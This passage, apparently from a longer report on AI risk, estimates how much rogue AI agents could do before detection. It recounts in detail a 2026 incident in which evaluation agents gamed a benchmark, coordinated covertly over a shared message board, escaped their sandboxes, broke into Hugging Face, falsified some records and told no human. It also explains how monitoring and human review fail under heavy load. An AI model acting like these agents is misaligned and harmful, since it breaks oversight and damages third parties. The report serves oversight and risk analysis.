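Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes, though the two figures come from different companies and different sets of cases. How much difference a faster intruder would make depends on how quickly the organisation notices. An organisation that takes two weeks will fail to stop the first move whether that move comes after 29 minutes or three, but a faster intruder would get more done in the remaining days. An organisation that normally catches intruders within the hour might contain the break-in to a single computer at the slower speed but not at the faster one.

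Mandiant reports that some intrusions take a long time to notice because the intruders hide in equipment such as routers, where ordinary monitoring software doesn't run and there may be no signal to look at. Intrusions with one such hidden program, BRICKSTORM, lasted an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found the program, they had deleted the records of how it got in.

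Even when there is evidence of an attack, the victim often isn't the one who finds it. Organisations first detected the attack themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time, because they wanted to be paid. If a rogue group of agents had no such reason to announce itself, victims would lose one of the ways they now find out.

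IBM reports much longer times. Of its 247 days, companies took an average of 183 to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The survey covered 602 organisations with incidents between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The total rose by 2.5% after five years of improvement, according to another law firm, Baker Donelson (2026). IBM uses averages, which a few very long cases can raise a lot, while Mandiant uses medians. The two companies also study different victims. Still, the 64 days are a reason not to assume that a problem ends soon after someone finds it.

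It is unclear how much AI contributed to any of this. IBM (2026) says that AI-driven attacks rose by 56% in a year and argues that faster attacks leave companies less time to respond. Mandiant has just as much reason to sell protection against AI, but it doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. It attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. The statistics therefore mostly describe attacks by humans, who need sleep and can deal with only a limited number of victims at once.

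### When there is more to review than people can read

People can also run out of attention while reviewing ordinary work. In most software companies, a developer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. If an agent's change is faulty or malicious, the reviewer is often the first person who can notice.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed, using AI tools with no limit on spending. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. That figure covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, and it includes the effects of other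 changes at the company. The study's main estimate of the gain linked to AI use is 1.46 times.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
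| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People commented on a smaller share of pull requests, but on about two-thirds more of them than before. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

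Careful review also stayed slow. Among pull requests that got written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from the first saved change to completion in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company's overall times fell from their peak because more changes bypassed human reviewers. He and colleagues conclude that this is how the company kept pace, since its reviewers had not become any faster.

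This didn't seem to harm the company. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately likely to open a repair after an AI-written change. But these are weak measures of safety, because somebody has to notice a fault before they can undo or repair it. If an agent hid something harmful in a change, it wouldn't show up in either figure.

This was one company with a generous budget and a public target, and others may handle the load differently. Some open-source projects show a more extreme pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the completed pull requests people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little previous ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

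In a larger comparison, it is less clear whether AI is the reason people review less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Review rates for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell from around 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of changes, including those with no sign of AI, so part of the decline may be because reviewers had less time for everything.

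### Approving by habit

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it, since some changes are simple and some are good. But the typical pull request in the study by He and colleagues grew from 35 lines to 61, so smaller changes don't explain the silent approvals. The researchers connect the pattern with older research on automation, which warns that people come to rely too much on a system they are supposed to supervise when they can't keep up with it.

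People who supervise agents face a similar problem when the agent has to ask permission before it acts. If an agent made a decision every 80 seconds, as Anthropic's agents do, and asked about each one, its supervisor would get 45 requests an hour. Ten agents would produce 450, or one every eight seconds. Nearly all of the requests would presumably be harmless, and after approving several hundred in a row, the supervisor might approve a harmful one out of habit.

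Code review is only indirect evidence for this. A single command is shorter and easier to judge than a 61-line change, which should help the supervisor. But reviewers can take hours or days over a pull request, and they still approved many more without comment as their load increased. A supervisor has less time, because the agent is waiting for an answer. In either case, the organisation's records would show that a person had approved the action, and an investigator could easily take this as proof that somebody had looked at it.

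### Which steps can automation shorten?

Where an organisation has installed monitoring, computers can already record a system's actions almost instantly. They can also do much of the reviewing. The company that He and colleagues studied extended automated review to most of its code in less than a year, which it could not have done by hiring reviewers.

Understanding is harder to speed up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers review code with AI, 79% of developers used it to help understand a change or guide their review. Only 13% used it to choose which pull requests to review first, although that might help most when there are too many to read. AI review also creates work, since 89% checked whether an AI tool's comments were valid. Automated monitoring of agents will save little time if a person has to investigate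 each warning, and a monitor built on the same model as the agents may miss the same things they do.

The decision to stop a system still depends mostly on the organisation. Somebody has to have the authority to stop it, know that they have it, and be reachable at five in the morning on a Saturday, and a faster computer doesn't provide any of these. An organisation can make the decision in advance, as CME had done and Knight had not, and let a computer carry it out. The stop can then take a fraction of a second, as long as the organisation still controls the machines involved.

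Making the decision in advance means accepting some false alarms. A five-second pause disrupts traders very little, so an exchange can trigger it without being sure that anything is wrong. Disconnecting a broker from the market, or shutting down 30,000 agents halfway through their work, is much more disruptive, so people will want better evidence first, and waiting for it lengthens the exposure window.

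## What did AI agents do before they were noticed in 2026?

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on computers with no direct access to the internet. Hugging Face locked the agents out after about two and a half days, and OpenAI took another week to realise they were its own.

Most of the detail comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They studied how the agents behaved, mainly from 7 to 13 July, and did not examine OpenAI's response, so almost all the information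 about what OpenAI's staff knew and did comes from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they state that, apart from the cuts they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Two months of notes

The agents began leaving each other messages in May. OpenAI ran each agent in its own closed-off environment, but many fetched software from the same internal service, Artifactory. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding notes like this the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

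By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. Some agents had also started using Hugging Face login credentials that other people had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that these early uses led to the July attack.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

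Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it out of service. Responders investigated on 5 July and discovered the administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. They then switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise that the board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

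Within about 20 hours of the first new runs, agents had found another way to leave messages. Most of them came to use a new board that started at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. Training may help explain why they found another channel so quickly. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the activity while the earlier board existed. It later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and erasing the messages did not change the model's weights.

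### A weekend inside Hugging Face

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents therefore looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers. But they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they spent days trying to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

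They turned to Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. The times below are in UTC, and the investigators had to reconstruct some of them.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posts them to the board |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose private data |
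| 11 July, 08:00 to 09:00 | Agents join the attack faster than at any other time |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents on the board stop at the same moment |
| 12 July, early morning | The remaining agents have administrator access to several parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents still running |

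Nobody has explained the sudden stop at 01:30. Because so many agents stopped together, Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs. The eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators were all inactive by early on 12 July, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face intervened.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. An AI system that sorts security alerts had flagged the break-in. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

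OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory. The alert concerned agents that had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure in a separate incident from the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident publicly the next day.

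### How long was each delay?

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First note between agents, 12 May | A team sees agents using the board, about 26 May | 14 days |
| That sighting | Monitoring alert, 27 June | 32 days |
| Monitoring alert | Outage, 4 July | 7 days |
| Evaluations resume, 7 July | OpenAI's next reported alert, 19 July | 12 days |
| First disclosure of Hugging Face's private data, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off access, 13 July | about 2½ days |
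| Hugging Face cuts off access | Hugging Face goes public, 16 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face goes public | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI makes the link | 1 day |

The detection time depends on who was detecting and when the count starts. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion within two and a half days, much faster than the 14-day median for detection alone in Mandiant's investigations. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible nine days after the first breach of Hugging Face and 69 days after the first note in May.

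Some of the delays came after people had seen the activity. On 27 June, responders investigated an alert and found the message board. Of the five steps that close an exposure window, they had completed recording and looking, and at least part of understanding. They then decided to let the run continue.

The alert on 27 June, the outage on 4 July and the breach on 11 July all fell on Saturdays, and the alert on 19 July fell on a Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. OpenAI doesn't attribute its own delays to weekends.

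Stopping the agents took OpenAI several more days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of internal models. They later found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had made the link.

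### Twelve hundred agents on one board

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main board by the end of 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of almost ten a minute. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents used the board.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues also found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Some may have helped only briefly. By 16:00 on 11 July, about 60% of all traffic on the board was about Hugging Face.

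The 90% figure covers only agents that found the board, most of which were stuck on tasks that no model had solved, so it doesn't show that nine in ten instances of any model would join an attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and nobody outside the company has reported checking it.

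The agents could see that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Hugging Face concluded that the aim was to steal the solutions, in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more, though they had little time to check how their software had sorted the motives.

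### Dividing the work

OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than others, which let them work for longer. About ten hours after the board started, its founder met a new agent that had the same task and much more budget left. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent became the main organiser of the research into cheating.

This second agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this organiser. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to separate lines of work.

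The founder's notes were enough for another agent to take over its work, but activity fell sharply after the attack's coordinators stopped on 12 July. That could mean the group depended on the coordinators, or that many of the ordinary members had stopped too.

Several agents often had the same ExploitGym task. Some found each other on the board and formed teams, either to cheat or to solve the task properly. Even working together on a proper solution broke the rules, because OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone.

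Some experiments could ruin an agent's chances of passing, so recruiters looked for volunteers that had little budget left or seemed unlikely to pass anyway. One agent volunteered to try to make its own environment restart and was not heard from again. Other agents soon warned others on the board not to repeat the attempt.

This looks something like the self-sacrifice that Shulman expected of copies, but many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. One agent tried to postpone a promised experiment by two hours, and another pressed it to keep its word. A third abandoned its own experiment because the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the group.

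### Conflicts and refusals

The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. In one team, a file disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't answer. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, then uploaded its own copy. The missing agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

Other attempts went badly. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another asked everyone to leave shared files alone, but somebody then overwrote them. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began adding digital signatures to important messages, and 19 of them signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

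A few agents declined to take certain actions. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another kept using stolen credentials but declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, a second vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get information or access, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

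None of the agents told a human about the activity. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the activity, the chance that none would report it would have been less than one in 100,000. Their silence fits the earlier example of copies that share a disposition not to report. But some agents saw no way to contact a person and others didn't think reporting was their job, so clear instructions and an easy way to report might have changed the result.

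The investigators believe the transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though parts of many transcripts are missing. Some agents falsified parts of their own records, mostly in small tests. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely heavily on analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They judged these analysis agents less reliable than human researchers, who would have avoided most of the errors given enough time. They also warn that the analysis may make the attacking agents look better coordinated than they were.

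### What the 17,600 actions measure

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the attackers took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily figures come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Getting out of the test environment and setting up outside it |
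| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

Most of these actions failed, according to Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). A failed attempt barely set the agents back, because they could quickly make another. Fortune also reports that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

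Dividing 17,600 actions by 700 agents is the wrong way to measure how fast each agent worked, for several reasons. It gives 25 actions per agent in four and a half days, or about one every four hours, which would be very slow for agents that together posted almost ten messages a minute.

The two numbers come from different evidence. Hugging Face counted actions recorded in logs on an outside computer the agents had used, while Wijk and colleagues counted participants from transcripts of the agents' work at OpenAI. The logs would not include an agent's reasoning, its reading of the board or the code it tested elsewhere, and an agent could help with the attack without leaving a trace in them. A logged action could also come from a script that ran without an agent choosing each step.

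Most of the 700 agents joined the attack on 11 July, and many stopped early the next morning. About 28% of the recovered actions took place before 11 July. At the pace of Anthropic's internal agents, one decision every 80 seconds, 700 agents would make about 756,000 decisions in a day, nearly 100 times the number of actions recovered from the busiest day.

The logs show that on 11 July the agents in the attack together took at least one action every 11 seconds on average. A human team could match that pace for an hour or two, but it would need to work in shifts to keep it up through the weekend.

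### Speed, numbers, communication and missed warnings

Speed mattered more at Hugging Face than at OpenAI. Less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of Hugging Face's servers, the agents had administrator access across several parts of its systems. At half the speed, they would have needed about 26 hours. Hugging Face took much longer than that to cut them off, although the unexplained stop on 12 July might have ended the attack first. At OpenAI, 12 days passed between the restart of the evaluations and the next reported alert, so even much slower agents would have had time to organise.

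Having many agents made rare discoveries more likely, since only one agent had to find working credentials and only one had to find the first way into a server. But extra agents did not remove the delays between steps that depended on one another. Getting from the credentials to the first private data took 19 hours, and running the first command took another 11, even with hundreds of agents joining in that morning. The number of agents also helped expose them, because their combined traffic brought down Artifactory on 4 July.

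Because the agents communicated, one agent's discovery could help the others. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's private data. Wijk and colleagues judge the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined, and the investigators find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

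Messages and files could also outlast the agents that left them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material from the earlier activity in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed the material they left.

The agents gained far more time from missed warnings than from their speed. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the board 46 days before the first breach of Hugging Face, investigated an alert 14 days before, and discovered the Artifactory takeover six days before. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face started after the restart and used a new board. But if the people who approved the restart had understood what the agents had been doing, they could have delayed the restart or watched for new messages.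 OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

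## How do human-scale intuitions mislead, and what is a better estimate?

Sixty-nine days passed between the agents' first note in May and the day OpenAI realised they had attacked Hugging Face. Anyone estimating what a group could do in that time will probably start from a human group, such as a gang or an office, and adjust. The resulting estimate can be hundreds of times too low. People who know that AI systems are fast and numerous can overshoot just as badly. A short calculation is more accurate than either guess, mostly because it requires a separate number for each way copies differ from people.

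### Five numbers and a chain

The estimate multiplies five inputs:

work done (person-hours) = copies × speed × hours run per day × days in the exposure window × useful share

Speed is how fast one instance reads, thinks and writes compared with a person. The useful share is the part of its effort that produces something the group needs. The rest goes to long-winded reasoning, failed attempts, work another instance has already done, messages and waiting.

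As an illustration, suppose 1,000 copies run at five times human speed, 24 hours a day, for ten days before anyone stops them, and a tenth of their effort is useful:

1,000 × 5 × 24 × 10 × 0.1 = 120,000 person-hours

That is about 60 working years at 2,000 hours a year. In the same ten days, ten people would each work about seven eight-hour days, or 560 hours in total. The copies do 214 times as much. They are 100 times as numerous, work 5 times as fast and run for about 4.3 times as many hours, but the useful share divides the result by ten. The comparison favors the ten people, because it counts all their working hours as useful.

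These are round numbers, and nobody has measured them for a real group of rogue agents. They imply that an instance does as much work in an hour as a person does in half an hour. In the translation of Bun, which suited agents unusually well, the figure was roughly 20 minutes. At that rate, the 1,000 copies would do about 80,000 person-hours of work.

A total in person-hours ignores the order in which the work has to happen, so the job's span has to fit into the window as well:

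days needed = span ÷ (speed × hours run per day) + outside waits

Suppose the plan contains a chain of steps that would take one person 1,000 hours. Agents working around the clock at five times human speed would need 8.3 days plus any waits, whether the group has ten copies or ten million. In a ten-day window, that leaves about 40 hours for waiting. If the agents have to wait three days for somebody to log in, they run out of time, however much other work they have done.

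Even if the copies never have to wait, the longest chain of dependent steps they can finish in ten days is 1,200 human hours, or about seven months of one person's working time. An engineer with a 60-year career could use what she learned each year to plan the next. The copies together work as many hours, but no step can build on more than seven months of earlier work.

The 8.3 days is also a minimum, because failures lengthen the chain. If each step works only half the time, one instance needs two tries per step on average, and the chain takes nearly 17 days. If ten instances try the same step at once, they will all fail only about once in a thousand times, provided their failures are independent. Most of their effort would be redundant, but the chain would stay close to 8.3 days. A low useful share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a group is badly organised, because it may be using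 the extra copies to save time.

### How much each input matters

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they are in the example.

| Input | Example | Person-hours with a lower value | Person-hours with a higher value | How well people know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1,000 | 12,000 (100 copies) | 1,200,000 (10,000 copies) | Well, if the developer started and counts them; poorly for a rogue deployment |
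| Speed | 5 times | 24,000 (human speed) | 240,000 (10 times) | Fairly well, since anyone running the model can time it |
| Hours per day | 24 | 40,000 (8 hours) | Already at the maximum | Well |
| Exposure window | 10 days | 24,000 (2 days) | 840,000 (70 days) | Only afterwards |
| Useful share | 10% | 12,000 (1%) | 600,000 (50%) | Hardly at all |

Nobody knows the exposure window in advance, and past cases don't help much in predicting it. It was two and a half days for Hugging Face and 69 days for OpenAI, and it averaged 393 days for intruders who used the hidden program BRICKSTORM. The useful share is even harder to estimate, because logs don't show it even afterwards. It also depends on the job. If the model can't do the work at all, the useful share is zero, which makes the whole product zero.

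Because the inputs are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. Suppose four of the inputs are each typically off by a factor of three in either direction, while the hours per day are nearly fixed. If all four errors pointed the same way, the estimate would be off by a factor of 81, but independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error is 3 to the power of √4, or nine. In the example, that gives a range from about 13,000 to 1.1 million person-hours.

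The inputs affect one another, however. More copies duplicate more of one another's work, which lowers the useful share. They are also easier to notice, as OpenAI's agents were when their traffic took Artifactory out of service, and this can shorten the window. Ten times as many copies will therefore usually do less than ten times as much useful work before somebody stops them.

### Guessing too low

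Ten days sounds short to people who measure it by what they could get done themselves. In that time, one employee works about 56 hours, enough to write a modest report. In the example, each day of delay gives the group another 12,000 person-hours, or six working years. A manager who postpones a decision until after the weekend gives the group 12 working years, though the delay feels short.

People also easily picture one fast worker instead of many, as Vinge did with his prisoner, and here that underestimates the work by a factor of 1,000. A single copy at five times human speed, running day and night with the same useful share, would do 120 person-hours in ten days. One person would need three weeks to do that much, so the result seems impressive but not alarming.

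Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July incident, made a version of this mistake even though she works on such threats professionally. Before the investigation, she assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She had seen reports that agents were leaving each other notes, but thought the reports might be garbled descriptions of the summaries agents write when their task history gets too long. If she had put five agents into the formula instead of the attack's actual total of about 700, the result would have been 140 times too low.

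Assumptions carried over from human employment lower the estimate further. If the 1,000 copies kept office hours, they would do 28,000 person-hours of work instead of 120,000. If the group also had to recruit, adding 100 members a day until it reached 1,000 on the tenth day, the total would fall to 15,400. Almost any firm would struggle to hire that fast, yet the estimate would still be nearly eight times too low for copies that all started at once and didn't keep office hours.

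Growth causes a different error. Suppose a group starts with ten copies and doubles every day. It has 5,120 copies on the tenth day and does about 123,000 person-hours of work over the ten days, almost the same as 1,000 copies running throughout. Somebody who sees ten copies on the first day and 20 on the second might expect ten more each day. That forecast gives 100 copies on the tenth day and a total of 6,600 person-hours, less than an eighteenth of the real figure. Half of the work is done on the last day, so stopping the group one day earlier would halve the total.

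### Do people really think in straight lines?

Psychologists have studied this last error for about 50 years under the name *exponential growth bias*. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of the research, uses Stango and Zinman's definition, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively." Even people with advanced education in mathematics show this bias.

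In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about a disease with 974 cases. Cases grew by 26% a day, doubling every three days, and would reach about a million in 30 days. Each student saw one version of the question and had to answer without a calculator.

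| Version of the question | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 26% a day: how many cases in 30 days? | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days: how many cases in 30 days? | 256,000 | 67% |
| Grows 26% a day: how long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days: how long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 21% |

Most of the students asked to guess a number guessed far too low, even though they knew about the bias. When students were asked to guess a time instead, the median student got it right.

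Lammers, Crusius and Gast had more success with a warning in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). They first asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, the guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. In a second experiment, a three-sentence warning about this error partly corrected it. In a third, all participants were told that cases were doubling every three days and asked to forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who also made an estimate for every third day along the way gave final forecasts 173% higher than those who estimated only the last day.

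Logarithmic charts, where equal steps up the scale stand for multiplication by the same factor, also help. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people judged growth much more accurately on a logarithmic scale than on an ordinary one, where they badly underestimated it and were overconfident.

None of these experiments concerned software, but doubling works the same way for agents as for infections, and the same remedies apply. A security team could ask how many days a growing group of agents would need to fill the available hardware, instead of how large the group will be next week. For example, ten copies that double daily would fill hardware with room for 10,000 in ten days.

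The results transfer less well in other respects. Students without calculators are not very comparable to engineers with a monitoring screen, who can let a computer project the curve. Groups of agents also don't have to grow smoothly. Over 50 agents found the July message board within a few hours, and Wijk and colleagues report that the number rose again when OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. A person who expected steady exponential growth would have misread that too. When an operator can start a thousand copies at once, growth depends on how much capacity the operator has, which is hard to infer from the early trend.

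### A thousand agents and ten

A related problem is *scope insensitivity*, in which people's concern doesn't rise in proportion to what is at stake. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026), 25 people played a government minister with up to £100,000 for each of several flood projects. They gave an average of £13,175 to save one person in their own country, £2,972 per person for a group of five, and £7.04 per person for a group of more than 10,000.

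The last figure exaggerates the effect, because a budget of £100,000 allowed at most about £9 per person for so large a group. But the amount per person had already fallen to £721 for a group of 32, when hardly anyone was giving the maximum.

This research applies only loosely to AI, because it measures how much people care or would pay, which has little to do with how well they estimate. A manager could calculate 120,000 person-hours correctly and still set aside about as much money to guard against 1,000 rogue agents as against ten. That might be partly sensible, since large groups duplicate a lot of work. In the same study's brain scans, activity in some areas rose with the amount at risk when participants read about their own possible losses in a lottery, but fell as the number of lives at risk in their own country grew. An executive who thinks of rogue agents as a financial exposure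 may therefore respond more to their number than one who thinks of them as a danger to strangers, though nobody in the study had to make that choice.

One remedy is to start from a single unit. *Unit Asking*, by Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues, reports a repeat of an earlier experiment in which donors say what they would give for one child before saying what they would give for a group. Donations rose, and the same method worked for animals and the environment. The equivalent for agents is to estimate what one copy gets done in a day, which is 12 person-hours in the example, and then multiply.

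### Germany and the slow-motion camera

In Steinhardt's forecast, the copies of a 2030 model do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. The researcher Rose Hadshar calculated that this would take about 40 million people working eight hours a day, five days a week and 50 weeks a year. That is more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers and slightly less than Germany's labour force of about 44 million. She also calculated that the forecast's 2,500 years of learning per day would be about a third of what all the world's PhD students manage in a day, and more than ten times the output of all AI researchers.

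Her comparison corrects several errors at once by accounting for the long hours and replacing one fast worker with a country full of people. But it leaves out the share of the effort that is useful and the span, the chain of steps that must be done in order. If a tenth of the effort were useful, the 40 million would shrink to 4 million. If all of Germany worked on one chain of experiments, most of the country would be waiting for the next result. One reader made a similar point that extra time may not bring a proportional increase in scientific breakthroughs.

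In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, AI researcher Andrew Critch recommends conveying AI's speed advantage by showing people a slow-motion video in which a crowd looks almost frozen. He then asks them to imagine AI systems acting ten million times faster than people for a year, while humans stand around like plants. He had tried the argument on about 30 people and shown the video to about half. His impression, without a formal comparison, was that those who watched it spent considerably more time thinking of ways things could go wrong.

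Critch's readers raised good objections. The figure of ten million rests on the same weak comparison between hardware and neurons that Bostrom used. One reader thought that 100 times was plausible and that the argument mostly held at that speed. Another pointed out that thinking 100 times faster doesn't make a machine move 100 times faster. A drone moving that much faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy, since the energy of motion rises with the square of speed. People also answer messages at their own pace, though Critch's defenders replied that a fast system could use the pauses to hold thousands of conversations at once and check its facts between sentences.

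The video leaves viewers thinking about speed, but for the agents of 2026 the number of copies matters more. In the example, speed contributes a factor of five and the number of copies a factor of 1,000. Anthropic's agents made a decision about every 80 seconds, so a person watching one would not feel almost motionless by comparison.

Whether a vivid film improves judgement seems to depend on how people use it. *Frozen by stress* describes a study by Hsee and Rottenstreich in which people who saw pandas presented in an emotionally rich way offered about as much to save one as to save four. In Chung (2025), *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?*, however, high-quality video led people to offer more for conserving more of the Amazon rainforest, as effectively as virtual reality did. A film that shows the quantity may help more than one that shows a single striking case. A screen showing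 a thousand agents at work might therefore be a better aid than a frozen crowd, though neither study tested that.

### Guessing too high

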